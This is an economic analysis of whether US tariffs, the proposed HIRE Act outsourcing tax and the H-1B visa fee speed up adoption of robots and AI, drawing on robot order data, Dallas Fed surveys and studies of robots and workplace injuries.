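The last row covers firms already in the United States for which the machine is not yet worth buying. If the cost of machine work falls by 5% a year relative to wages, as assumed earlier, a 25% duty delays the purchase by about 1.3 years, and wages would have to rise by almost 7% to cancel the delay. Since far more firms are already in the country than are likely to move there, a duty on machines could easily prevent more automation than a tariff on products creates. This is the most serious problem for premise 5, and it remains even if the tariff on products works as its supporters hope.

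The delay is longest for cheap robots that need little installation work. Suppose a small workshop can buy a Chinese collaborative robot for $30,000 and install it for another $10,000. With $2,000 of yearly maintenance, the robot costs $10,000 a year. If duties add 40%, the highest combined rate on Chinese robots until 2028, the yearly cost rises to $12,400. At a labour cost of $28 an hour, the robot must then save 443 hours of work a year to cover its cost, instead of 357. Costs would take more than four years to fall enough to offset the duties, compared with 1.3 years for the larger machine.

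Small firms also pay more to finance a duty. The $50,000 duty in the worked example costs the firm $10,000 a year at an interest rate of 8% and $13,500 at 15%.

A duty scheduled for later encourages firms to buy sooner. The metal duty on robots rises from 15% to 25% at the start of 2028, which would add $20,000 to the price of the machine. Suppose a firm makes 4,500 units a year and expects to make 5,500 in 2028. Using the machine in 2027 would cost it $12,000 more than hand work, but buying then would avoid the $20,000, so the firm would save $8,000 by buying a year early. Robot orders could therefore surge in 2027 and fall in 2028 without any lasting increase in automation. The possible Section 232 duty gives firms a weaker reason to buy early, because they don't know whether it will take effect.

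### Whether a domestic industry would lower costs

Supporters of machinery duties can reply that the duties would create an American robot industry, which might make automation cheaper later. But suppose, in the example, that a 25% duty lasts ten years, after which American hardware costs 10% less than imports would have cost without the duty. Each buyer pays an extra $10,000 a year for ten years and saves $4,000 a year afterwards. Even ignoring interest, the buyer would need 25 years of savings to recover the extra $100,000.

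The reply is stronger if domestic manufacturers make robots easier to install. Local work accounts for $400,000 of the machine's cost, so cutting that by one-eighth would offset the entire $50,000 duty. A robot maker with engineers and spare parts nearby might achieve that. But foreign companies can also employ engineers in Michigan or Ohio, and several already do, so the duty may not be necessary.

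Sun estimates that American machine tool output would need to rise by 63% to close the gap between imports and exports, and by 83% to replace every import. Orders are at a record, up 45% in the first nine months of 2026, and builders are short of workers, castings and imported components. A duty would add to the orders they are already struggling to fill.

In 1986, after a Section 232 inquiry, the Reagan administration tried to protect the domestic industry by persuading Japan and Taiwan to limit their machine-tool exports. The industry might have shrunk further without those limits, but four decades later the United States still imports half of its machine tools, including most of the precise ones.

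## What followed the tariffs of 2018–2019 and 2025–2026

Premise 6 is that tariffs add a lot of automation beyond what would have happened anyway. We can now check this for robots against two rounds of American tariffs. Economists have studied the first round in detail, though they mostly looked at jobs. Robot orders rose strongly during the second round, but so did several other factors that lead firms to buy robots.

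### Jobs and costs after 2018

In *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, Flaaen and Pierce (2019) separately measured three ways the new tariffs could affect a manufacturing industry: how much of the American market for its products they covered, how much of its costs they covered, and how much of its output faced foreign retaliation. They then compared industries month by month, before and after the tariffs.

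An industry at the 75th percentile of exposure to tariff protection, higher input costs and foreign retaliation lost 1.8% of its jobs relative to one at the 25th percentile. Protection raised employment by 0.4%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while higher input costs reduced it by 1.3% and retaliation by 0.9%. Factory prices rose by 2.9%, entirely because of input costs.

Output did not clearly change, even with fewer workers. Flaaen and Pierce attribute this to an unusually large backlog of orders that manufacturers were still working through, which is a better explanation than automation.

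The 2018–2019 tariffs were also badly suited to encouraging automation, because they fell overwhelmingly on the materials, parts and machines that factories buy. Ferrante and colleagues found that the 2025 increases fell mainly on consumer goods. The second round could therefore affect factories differently.

Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Help for the Heartland*, looked for gains in places the tariffs protected by following 722 commuting zones from January 2016 to December 2019. In a simple comparison, employment fell in the more protected zones, but those zones had already been growing more slowly before 2018. After adjusting for this and for each zone's mix of industries, they estimate that import tariffs raised the employment rate by 0.11 percentage points in a zone with average protection, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 0.28. Foreign retaliation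 lowered the employment rate by about as much as the tariffs may have raised it.

Local earnings did not clearly rise either, which is weak evidence against the idea that tariffs raised labour costs for all employers. But wages also stayed flat after the braceros (Mexican guest workers) left, and tomato growers still bought machines.

### Capital spending without extra jobs

In the same study, Autor and colleagues also compared manufacturing industries, using annual surveys of spending on buildings and equipment. This is a small part of the study, but its result is the most useful one for automation. Multiplying their estimates by the average industry's protection in 2019 gives the following differences from an industry with no protection.

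| Outcome in 2019 | Estimated difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.7% | 0.0% to +1.4% |
| Prices | +0.4% | +0.1% to +0.8% |
| Employees | +0.1% | −0.5% to +0.7% |
| Spending on contract work | +2.0% | −2.7% to +6.7% |
| Capital spending | +3.0% | −0.3% to +6.2% |

Protected industries seem to have spent more on capital without hiring more people, as premise 6 implies. But the capital estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual level, and it includes spending on roofs and forklifts as well as robots. The extra spending is also small relative to the capital an industry already has. If a year's spending normally equals a tenth of the capital stock, two years at 3% above normal add 0.6% to the stock.

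Some of the missing employees may have been agency workers. The estimate for contract work is positive, though very uncertain.

But Flaaen and Pierce cite work by Amiti, Kong and Weinstein that found that companies that traded more with China invested less after the government announced new tariffs. The 3% therefore does not measure the change in investment nationwide.

### The washing machines that came home

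Washing machines are the best-documented case of tariffs bringing production to the United States. When the government put duties on washers from South Korea and Mexico, Samsung and LG moved production to China, and after duties on Chinese washers followed, they moved it to Thailand and Vietnam. In February 2018 the government put tariffs on large washers from every country. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot found that the earlier duties shifted production between countries, while the 2018 tariffs raised American prices. Washer prices rose about 12%, and so did the prices of dryers, which faced no tariff but which shops often sell in pairs with washers. Manufacturers announced or created about 1,800 American jobs, and the tariffs cost consumers more than $800,000 a year per job.

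LG's new factory in Clarksville, Tennessee, opened in 2019 with plans for about 600 workers and 1.2 million washers a year. At full capacity, it would produce 2,000 washers per worker each year, or roughly one for every hour of work. LG buys some of the parts, which raises output per worker, but the factory clearly needed less labor than an old-fashioned assembly line.

It's harder to say that the tariff caused any automation. LG announced the plant in February 2017, a year before the broad tariff but after the duties on Chinese washers. LG's factories in Asia may also have used many of the same machines.

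### Robot orders after the first tariffs

The first tariffs do not appear to have set off a surge of automation, since none is visible in the order figures collected by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade group for North American robot suppliers.

| First nine months of | Robots ordered in North America |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 27,294 |
| 2020 | 21,072 |
| 2021 | about 29,000 |
| 2025 | 26,441 |

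The 2017 figure was a record, up 14% from 2016, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *North American Automation Market Shattering Records in 2017*. Reuters' *North American companies rush to add robots as demand surges* (2021) confirms that the record stood until 2021, so neither 2018 nor 2019 beat the last year before the tariffs. Buyers broke the record in 2021, when they were struggling to find workers after the pandemic.

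Installations followed a slightly different pattern from orders, because robots arrive months after firms order them. The United States installed a record of about 40,400 robots in 2018, when buyers were still receiving machines ordered during the 2017 boom. Most of the tariffs on China started in late September 2018 or later. In 2019 installations fell by 17%, to about 33,300.

These figures support Perrigo's statement that automation did not rise much after 2018, but they can't rule out a modest effect. Orders in this market can swing by a quarter or more within a few years, mainly because car makers buy robots in bursts when they bring out new models, so an extra 3% from tariffs would be too small to detect. Orders might also have fallen further without the tariffs, though Auray and colleagues, who found a shift towards routine workers in the same period, would expect them to have fallen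 less.

### Tariffs since 1840

Two years is a short time to judge a tariff. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs* (den Besten and Känzig, 2026) identifies 35 major changes in American tariffs since 1840. It then traces what followed the 21 that politicians made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, such as a party's belief in free trade.

After the average tariff rises by one percentage point, GDP falls by up to 0.9% and manufacturing output by more than 1.5%, relative to where they would have been. Imports drop immediately by about 4%, and exports later fall by about 2%. Output stays low for several years.

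Lower output leaves fewer factories with enough volume to justify a robot, even if the protected industries do well. But I trust the direction of this estimate much more than its size. The average tariff rose by far more than one point in 2025, and output did not fall in proportion. The method also treats a tariff increase as having the opposite effect of an equal cut, which is doubtful for the same reasons that the China shock is hard to reverse.

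### Orders and installations in 2025 and 2026

American factories installed 38,400 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026). That was 12% more than in 2024, when installations had fallen 9% to 34,200 (International Federation of Robotics, 2025). These figures imply about 37,600 installations in 2023, so the 2025 total was only 2% higher than two years earlier. Manufacturing Dive (2026) ranks 2025 as the third-best year on record, behind 2018 and 2022.

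Orders have risen faster. North American companies ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.8% from a year earlier, according to A3 figures from The Robot Report cited in O'Shei's *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (2026). ManufacturingTomorrow's *Robot Orders Accelerate in Q3 as Automation Becomes a Strategic Imperative* (2025) gives A3's total for the same quarter of 2025 as 8,806, which is consistent with that increase. The 2026 total is also high by past standards, about 11% above the third quarter of 2021.

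Robot orders began to recover before the 2025 tariffs. According to The Robot Report, the last quarter of 2025 was the sixth in a row with year-over-year growth in orders, so the run started in the third quarter of 2024, before the presidential election. Companies ordered 10,325 robots in the last quarter of 2025, only 6% fewer than in the summer of 2026.

Uncertainty may have held robot orders back at first. Alex Shikany, an executive at A3, said in late 2025 that economic and policy uncertainty had made it "a challenging environment for capital investment", according to Food Logistics' *Robot Orders Accelerate as Automation Becomes Strategic Imperative for F&B, OEMs*. A slow 2025 followed by a stronger 2026 is roughly what Acemoglu predicted when the tariffs began, but it is also consistent with an ordinary recovery.

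Factory employment and construction show little sign of mass reshoring. In January 2026, Fortune reported that car manufacturing jobs had fallen every month since the tariffs of April 2025. New robots can't explain much of that decline, since machines ordered in the summer of 2025 would hardly have been running by January. Spending on factory construction more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, largely because of subsidised chip and battery plants, and was already falling in the first half of 2025.

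McKinsey partner Mike Conway told the *Financial Times* that most manufacturers are now trying to get more out of old factories rather than build new ones, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng. General Motors, for example, plans to move production of the Chevrolet Blazer from Mexico to an existing plant in Tennessee, where it is due to start in 2027. If this is typical, most of the robots in the 2026 figures went to existing US factories, and the main wave of relocated production, if there is one, has yet to arrive.

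### Whether orders rose most where protection rose most

The largest increase in robot orders in the third quarter of 2026 came from semiconductor and electronics makers, whose orders rose by 97.6%, even though this industry got relatively little new protection. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers, smartphones and most chips from the "reciprocal" tariffs, and the chip duty of January 2026 is narrow. If tariffs caused the rise in robot orders, industries with more new protection should have bought more robots.

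The car industry looks more promising for the tariff explanation, because it has been heavily protected under Section 232 since the spring of 2025. Robot orders from car-parts makers rose by 90.4%, but they had fallen by 25% a year earlier (Plastics Machinery & Manufacturing, *A3 report shows growth in robot orders over 2024*, 2025), so the net increase over the two years was about 43%.

| Buyers | Third quarter 2025, on a year earlier | Third quarter 2026, on a year earlier | Over both years |
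|---|---|---|---|
| Car makers | +68% | +7.5% | +81% |
| Car-parts makers | −25% | +90.4% | +43% |
| All buyers | +11.6% | +24.8% | +39% |

Over two years, orders from car-parts makers grew about as fast as those from other buyers. Car makers' orders grew twice as fast, which fits the tariff explanation. But single quarters are a poor guide to this industry, and its installations in the United States fell by 1% in 2025. Installations by food companies, which face less import competition than most manufacturers, rose by 30%.

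Parts makers may have ordered robots because their customers had already done so. Shikany said in early 2026 that car makers often order robots before their suppliers do, according to DBusiness' *Robot Orders Surged 6.6% in 2025 on Strong Investment in Automation*. A car maker that installs a new line one year needs new parts the next, regardless of tariffs.

Three industries are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign so far that robot orders follow protection closely.

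### Other reasons to buy robots

The boom in AI data centres best explains the rise in electronics, because machines do much of the work of assembling servers. ASMPT, a Hong Kong-listed maker of electronics assembly equipment, took 122% more orders for its circuit-board machines in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. 鄢, 谌 and colleagues (2026), in *电子行业ASMPT 26Q3跟踪报告*, attribute this mainly to AI servers and add that demand in the Americas was accelerating. At Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-assembly equipment, orders rose by 96%, according to EconoTimes' *Besi's Third-Quarter Order Value Nearly Doubles as Revenue Outlook Holds* (2026).

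Electronics made up about 8% of American robot installations in 2025. If its share of North American orders was similar, the doubling of its orders explains nearly a third of the total increase in orders in the third quarter of 2026. Tariffs, or the threat of them, may have led some companies to assemble servers in Texas instead of Taiwan, but they did not create the demand for servers.

Robot demand has also risen in countries without such tariffs. Factories worldwide installed 11% more robots in 2025, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026), so American growth was close to the average. Japanese manufacturers took orders for 67,003 robots in the third quarter of 2026, up 36%, and the value of both orders and production set records. JARA's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026) attributes the growth in exports mainly to electronics assembly in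 China, Thailand and other Asian countries. North American orders therefore grew more slowly than total orders at the Japanese companies that supply many of America's robots.

Those companies are not keeping up. They produced 51,414 robots that quarter, and shipments rose by only 5%. Some of the robots that American firms ordered in the summer of 2026 may not be working until well into 2027.

Tax changes probably matter less than their prominence suggests. In July 2025 Congress restored the right to deduct the full price of new equipment in the first year. At a 21% tax rate, immediately deducting the worked example's $600,000 machine saves a firm $126,000 in tax. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save $25,200 a year, which is worth about $109,000 today at 8% interest. The change is worth at most $17,000, or 3% of the price, and less in practice because the old rules already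 allowed part of the deduction up front. By comparison, a 15% duty on the machine's imported hardware costs $30,000. The write-off most helps profitable small firms that are short of cash and can't easily borrow.

Buyers and sellers of robots most often cite a shortage of workers as the reason to automate. Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid-robot company Agility, told the *Financial Times* that older workers in repetitive physical jobs are retiring and young people don't want to replace them, the Russian news agency PRIME reports. The head of an 11-person supplier in Texas told the newspaper that one worker now runs one machine but might eventually look after five. Johnson has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the shortage is real and predates the tariffs. In a 2024 survey of more than 200 manufacturers, cited by Helper, over 65% named recruiting and keeping workers as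 their main difficulty.

A labour shortage that already existed in 2024 can't by itself explain why orders sped up in 2026. Tighter immigration limits since January 2025 might explain it, because they reduce the supply of workers, as the end of the bracero programme did. Reshoring also adds to the shortage, as Johnson points out, so part of what firms call a labour shortage could be an indirect effect of tariffs. Surveys that ask managers for their reasons won't separate the effect of tariffs from that of the labour shortage.

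Finally, some buyers may have ordered early in case the Section 232 inquiry, still undecided that summer, led to a duty on robots. If this was an important motive, orders should weaken over the following quarters.

### How large the tariffs' effect could be

Even under generous assumptions, tariffs have a modest effect on the number of robots in American factories. In the third quarter of 2026, North American companies ordered 2,183 more robots than a year before. If that gap lasted a full year, it would total about 8,700 robots, or 2.2% of the 393,700 working in American factories in 2024, when the stock grew by 3%. If tariffs caused the whole increase and every robot went to the United States, tariffs would add about nine months of growth at the 2024 rate for each year the gap lasted.

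Tariffs are unlikely to explain all of it, because much else was happening. If they explain a quarter, the gain is about two months a year. That would still matter if it continued for a decade, and relocated plants could increase it starting in 2027. But it is much smaller than the transformation that both supporters and critics of the tariffs sometimes describe, and the effect could be negative if uncertainty and higher machine prices deterred more buyers than protection created.

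### A comparison that would isolate the effect

A better estimate needs detailed data on robot purchases and a separate measure for each way that tariffs affect a firm. Autor and colleagues provide a good measure of protection:

protection = 100 × share of output sold at home × share of American spending that goes to the taxed imports × rise in ln(1 + tariff).

Suppose an industry sells 80% of its output at home, the taxed imports make up 10% of the American market, and the tariff rises from 20% to 30%. The industry's measured protection is then 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 × (ln 1.3 − ln 1.2), or 0.64. The shares must come from before the tariff, since the tariff changes what people buy. Researchers would then estimate how robot purchases respond to protection, holding constant duties on the industry's materials, duties on its machines, foreign retaliation and the industry's exposure to the AI boom.

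Comparing American industries with the same industries abroad would help to remove worldwide changes. The numbers here are invented.

| Growth in robot purchases | Protected industry | Unprotected industry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Germany | 22% | 17% | 5 points |

The protected industry is buying more robots in Germany too, perhaps because the robots made for it have improved. Subtracting the German difference leaves 7 points that might be due to American tariffs. The estimate would be too high if the tariffs took orders away from German factories and made them buy fewer robots.

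The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 offers another test. It ended some tariffs and left others in place, for legal reasons unrelated to how any industry was doing. Within days, the general duty on Vietnamese goods fell from 20% to 10%, while the duty on steel stayed at 50%. If protection leads to automation, robot orders should have weakened at firms that lost some protection relative to firms that kept theirs. But many firms correctly expected new tariffs to replace the old ones, which weakens the test.

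Any of these studies would also have to count new factories. A sample of plants that were open in 2024 could be used to measure how protection affects existing manufacturers, but it would leave out a kettle factory that opened in Ohio in 2027 because of the tariff.

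## AI software and office work

Premise 6 covers AI software as well as robots. Firms pay no duty on AI software and use it mostly for office work, so tariffs on goods can affect its adoption only indirectly. But a government can also impose trade barriers on office work itself.

### How a duty on goods reaches software

Tariffs are most obviously linked to the adoption of AI software in offices through lower profits. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's survey *Special Questions* (2025), 38% of Texas firms said in April 2025 that it was harder to pass on price increases than three months earlier. The bank also reports that 58% of firms expected tariffs to reduce their profit margins, twice the share in June 2019.

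By the break-even rule, lower profits do not make AI more worthwhile. But a manager who ignored a possible saving in good years may look for it in a bad one, much as the Great Lakes iron mines changed their work rules only in a crisis. Lower profits also leave less money to invest, and 40% of the Texas firms expected to cut capital spending. Having less to invest is a bigger problem for robots than for AI software, which a firm can usually rent by the month, so lower profits might push some firms from machines towards software.

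Tariffs also create office work. An importer of machinery now has to find out whether steel makes up 15% of a machine's weight, and a buyer of kettles has to compare suppliers again each time the duty on Vietnamese goods changes. AI can help with both tasks, which adds to its use. But much of this work did not exist before the tariffs, so using AI for it replaces few existing workers.

Tariffs also make data centres more expensive, which works against AI adoption, but the increase is less than 1% in the earlier example because the chips are exempt.

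### What Texas firms planned

The best direct evidence comes from the following month's survey, in which the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2025) asked firms that were affected by tariffs, or expected to be, whether they were "planning to increase the use of automation and/or artificial intelligence (AI) in response". Of the 263 firms that answered, 10.6% said "yes, definitely", 15.2% said "yes, probably", 51.7% said no and 22.4% did not know. About 32% of the 71 manufacturers said yes, compared with 23% of the 192 service firms and retailers, but this gap could be due to chance.

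The figure of a quarter of firms counts any increase, however small, and combines robots with AI. Some of the firms that said yes gave reasons that had little to do with tariffs. A metal fabricator said "it's mostly because we cannot get enough labor", and a transport company said it needed to automate regardless of tariffs. A furniture maker came closer to the popular argument. Its materials were getting more expensive, so it planned to look at automation to reduce labour costs.

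Yousuf and Leigh found in *Texas firms open to AI as tariff work-around strategy* that around 85% of the firms open to using AI to work around tariffs already used it. Tariffs might therefore have been a reason to start using AI for only about ten firms out of 263. Yousuf and Leigh expect tariffs to boost AI adoption slightly, mainly by leading existing users to use it more.

The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) show how AI use has changed, but the bank did not repeat the tariff question in its May 2026 survey on AI.

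| Texas firms using AI | April 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 28.2% | 49.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| Service firms | 41.4% | 62.2% | 69.4% | 69.2% |

AI use rose by about 7 percentage points among both manufacturers and other firms between May 2025 and May 2026, which gives no sign that tariffs had a large effect on adoption. If tariffs had led many firms to adopt AI, use should have risen more among manufacturers, because they buy and sell far more of the goods that tariffs cover. Over the previous 13 months, most of them before the new tariffs, AI use had risen by about 21 points in both groups. The latest survey included only 74 manufacturers, so it could miss an effect of several points, and the figures don't show whether existing users now rely on AI more.

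AI is less common nationally than in Texas. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Even in Texas, many firms use it lightly. Of the manufacturers there that had adopted AI by May 2026, 30% were only testing it, and just 15% said many of their employees used it regularly.

### A tax on outsourcing

A bill in the US Congress would work roughly like a tariff on foreign office work. The *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act*, or HIRE Act, would tax American companies 25% on payments to foreign persons for services that reach American consumers. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) describes it as "functionally a service-sector tariff".

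Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the bill on 5 September 2025, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025). Eleven days later, Democrats blocked his attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, his office reported in *Moreno Bill to Crackdown on Foreign Outsourcing Blocked by Senate Democrats* (2025). A specialist interviewed in Thomson Reuters' *Outsourcing bill catches tax community's attention* thought its best chance was to be included in a Republican budget bill before the end of September 2026. There is no sign that Congress passed it by then, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

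An invented example shows what such a tax might do. An American insurer pays a contractor in India $12 an hour to process claims forms, work that would cost $35 an hour in the United States. AI could replace each hour of the contractor's work for $11 plus 0.2 hours of human checking. The insurer would buy the AI from an American company, so the tax would not apply to that payment.

| Cost of one hour's worth of claims work | No tax | 25% tax |
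|---|---|---|
| Contractor works by hand | $12.00 | $15.00 |
| Contractor runs the AI and checks the results | $13.40 | $16.75 |
| Insurer runs the AI, contractor checks the results | $13.40 | $14.00 |
| Insurer runs the AI, its own staff check the results | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Insurer's own staff work by hand | $35.00 | $35.00 |

Without the tax, the contractor does the work by hand. With the tax, the insurer does best to run the AI itself and pay the contractor only for checking. The tax therefore replaces foreign workers with software, and it would have to exceed 192% to bring any work to Americans. The kettle firm bought its machine only after the tariff brought the factory home, whereas the insurer can use AI without moving the work first.

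The tax gives the contractor no such reason to adopt AI, because it applies to the whole bill whether people or software did the work. Like the duty on imported robots, it could even slow adoption at American companies that pay foreign contractors to install and maintain their software. The Bloomberg commentary argues that without enough trained workers at home, the tax would raise IT costs and set back modernisation.

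### Whether AI already replaces bought-in work

There is little evidence that AI replaces outsourced work, even without a tax. In the May 2026 Texas survey, a wholesaler said it was using AI for one-off projects for which it might normally have hired outside professionals. Other firms said AI had taken over tasks such as coding, contract review and accounts payable, which companies often send to contractors. None of the firms said in their comments that the work had been done abroad.

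A programming company, by contrast, said that it works much faster with AI and now charges less for projects, and that most of its customers already expect a lower price. If this is common, AI may make outsourcing cheaper rather than end it, which could give firms more reason to outsource office work they now do in-house.

Employment surveys would probably miss much of any replacement of workers by AI. Only about 10% of AI-using firms in Texas said AI had reduced their need for workers, while 76% reported no effect. But a firm that let an outside supplier's contract expire could truthfully report no effect on its own staff. Payments to foreign contractors, broken down by type of work, would be a better measure.

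### The fee on H-1B visas

The H-1B visa lets American employers bring in foreign specialists, many of them programmers. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) required employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for a worker from abroad, starting on 21 September 2025.

The courts have disagreed about whether the president can charge the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. A judge upheld the fee in December 2025 (Mekelburg, 2025, *Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge*). Two months later the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, and business groups argued that the fee was also a tax that only Congress could impose (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says*). On 8 June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the fee as an unlawful tax, according to the law firm Ogletree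 Deakins (2026). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

Trump nevertheless extended the restriction to September 2027, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). The extension did not lift the court's order, so as of late September 2026 employers did not have to pay.

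The Department of Homeland Security is trying to reach the same result through an ordinary regulation. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a fee of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual visa limit. Fisher Phillips' *DHS Proposes New $100K H-1B Fee Through Formal Rulemaking* explains that, unlike the original fee, this one would also apply to new hires already in the United States. Comments closed on 24 September. The only new charge to become final is much smaller. *US H-1B Rule Raises Extension Fees for Firms* (2026) reports that some companies must now pay $4,000 or $4,500 when they extend a visa as well as when they first apply. The rule covers companies with at least 50 workers in the United States, more than half of them on H-1B or L-1 visas (the L-1 is for transfers within a company).

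### Hiring at home, moving abroad or using AI

An employer that won't pay the $103,265 H-1B fee for a programmer from Bangalore could hire an American, open a job in Bangalore or give some of the work to AI. The fee makes hiring in Bangalore more attractive, because it applies only to people who come to the United States. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, who opposes the fee, warned in IANS's *H-1B fee may drive American jobs abroad* (2026) that it could have this effect. The advocacy group FWD.us, which also opposes the fee, predicts that jobs will move abroad or go unfilled, and criticises DHS in *The H-1B Tax Would Price America Out of the Global Race* for not considering offshoring.

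When a job moves to Bangalore, where pay is lower, automating it with AI saves less money. The barrier then has the opposite effect from the one in premise 1, because the employer has less reason to automate the job than if the programmer had come to work in Seattle. The HIRE Act would offset part of the advantage of lower pay by taxing payments for work done abroad. Together, the barrier and the Act would encourage AI more than either would alone.

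The fee might also leave the number of foreign programmers unchanged. DHS expects it to raise about $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*. That is the current annual limit, so if DHS is right, employers will still use every visa, and the fee will change only which employers get them. Even if employers used none of the visas, 85,000 jobs a year is a tiny share of an American workforce of more than 160 million.

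No study has yet measured how employers responded to the original fee, which was in force for less than nine months. In February 2025, before the fee existed, the Dallas Fed gave 58 Texas firms a list of staffing measures and let them choose more than one. About 40% chose labour-saving technology, 34% chose contract labour or outsourcing, and 29% chose hiring more citizens and permanent residents. With so few firms, even the largest of these differences, between technology and domestic hiring, could be due to chance. The answers suggest that firms combine these measures, so a barrier to foreign workers probably leads to some AI adoption, some offshoring and some domestic hiring.

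### Two weeks of falling prices

Even where a barrier does make office labour more expensive, the price of AI is falling so fast that the effect on the date of adoption may be tiny. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The earlier date-shift formula then becomes

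years gained = ln(1 + rise in labour cost) ÷ ln 13.

For a 10% rise, that is 0.095 ÷ 2.565, or 0.037 years, which is about two weeks.

| Change in labour cost | Rise | Adoption comes forward by |
|---|---|---|
| A general rise in pay | 10% | 14 days |
| The proposed H-1B fee, spread over three years for an employee who costs $150,000 a year | 23% | 29 days |
| The HIRE Act tax | 25% | 32 days |
| Work moves from a wage of $8 to one of $40 | 400% | 7½ months |

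For a machine whose cost falls by 5% a year relative to wages, the same 10% wage rise brings adoption forward by almost two years. Tariffs on data-centre equipment affect the timing of AI adoption even less than wages do. If they raised the price of AI by 1%, they would delay adoption by about a day and a half.

In the claims example, the AI becomes cheaper than the untaxed contractor once its cost falls from $11 to $9.60. If the whole $11 is the cost of running the model, that drop takes 19 days, so the HIRE Act would bring the switch to AI forward by the same 19 days.

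### When the model is not the main expense

The two-week figure applies only if the cost of running the model is what stops a firm from automating, and for most office work it probably isn't. In Epoch AI's own example, a score of 75% on a science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. A firm that still hasn't automated a task at such low prices must have another reason.

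Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on staff for a task that AI could do for $123,000 a year. Running the model accounts for $8,000 of that, and this cost almost disappears within a year. The other $115,000 covers fitting the AI into the company's systems, maintaining it and insuring against its mistakes. This part falls by only 5% a year, so AI takes about 2.8 years to become cheaper than staff. If labour costs rise by 10%, it takes about one year. The rise therefore brings adoption forward by 1.8 years, compared with two weeks if the whole cost fell as fast as the cost of running the model.

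But more expensive labour can also raise these other costs. Programmers install AI systems, so a fee on foreign programmers could raise the cost of installing AI along with the cost of the work it replaces. If the $115,000 also rose by 10%, the company would still have to wait about 2.8 years, so the barrier would not have shortened the wait. Higher pay also raises the cost of having people check the AI's work.

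Several Texas firms mention costs of this kind. One professional-services firm said learning to use AI, overseeing its security and paying for the tools partly offset the time AI saved on documents. A lender said the big problem in developing its own models was the expertise and money needed to use them properly.

An experiment with German tax advisers shows that firms can leave automation unused long after it becomes possible. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and showed a random selection of them expert estimates of how much of their profession's work computers could do. The estimates were higher than most advisers had guessed: 62% for tax advisers and 100% for tax clerks, whose bookkeeping and payroll work ordinary software could handle even before generative AI.

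Firms that saw the estimates became more likely to plan to adopt AI and train their staff, but their plans for hiring and dismissals did not change, and neither did their job advertisements. They expected clerks to serve more clients, which raises revenue because German law largely fixes the price of tax advice. Not knowing what the software could do was part of what had kept these firms from adopting it, and information changed their plans without any rise in wages.

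The same offices also give reason to doubt that higher labour costs would have a large effect on adoption where reorganisation is the obstacle. Brüll and colleagues note that adoption depends on regulation and organisational change as well as on what the technology can do. Tax clerks have been hard to hire in Germany for years, and software for their core tasks already exists, yet the offices still employ them.

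## Whether faster deployment puts pressure on safety

The claim that faster adoption puts pressure on safety could be about worker injuries, the reliability of a firm's AI systems, or whether the companies building advanced AI keep it under control. No study appears to have measured how tariffs affect any of these, so anyone who argues for a link has to infer it from research on robots, imports and competition.

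### Robots and injuries in factories

Robots seem to make factories safer overall. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, used US government injury records from about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in hazardous industries, between 2005 and 2011. They estimated each area's exposure to robots much as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had estimated exposure to Chinese imports. An extra 1.34 robots per thousand workers lowered injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16%, and by 28% in manufacturing. The actual increase over those six years was much smaller, at 0.37 robots per thousand workers, which implies about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers.

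The improvement was in milder injuries, such as those that moved workers to lighter duties. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on injuries that kept people off work, though employers may report those injuries less reliably.

Workplace deaths may have risen as robots spread. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, compared 33 American states and found that 10% more exposure to robots lowered the rate of non-fatal injuries by 0.9% but raised the rate of fatal ones by 1.3%. For 1996 to 2010, that works out at about 33,000 fewer non-fatal injuries and 42 more deaths a year. Robots can't have killed that many people directly, because a search of official records found only 41 robot-related deaths in the 26 years from 1992 to 2017. Either robots make the rest of the work deadlier, or the estimate reflects something else about those states.

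De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, found that a 10% increase in robots reduced injuries in European manufacturing by about 2% between 2011 and 2019. The reduction appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries where industrial relations strongly protect workers. Reshoring a kettle factory, which is not high-tech, might therefore bring less of this benefit than reshoring electronics.

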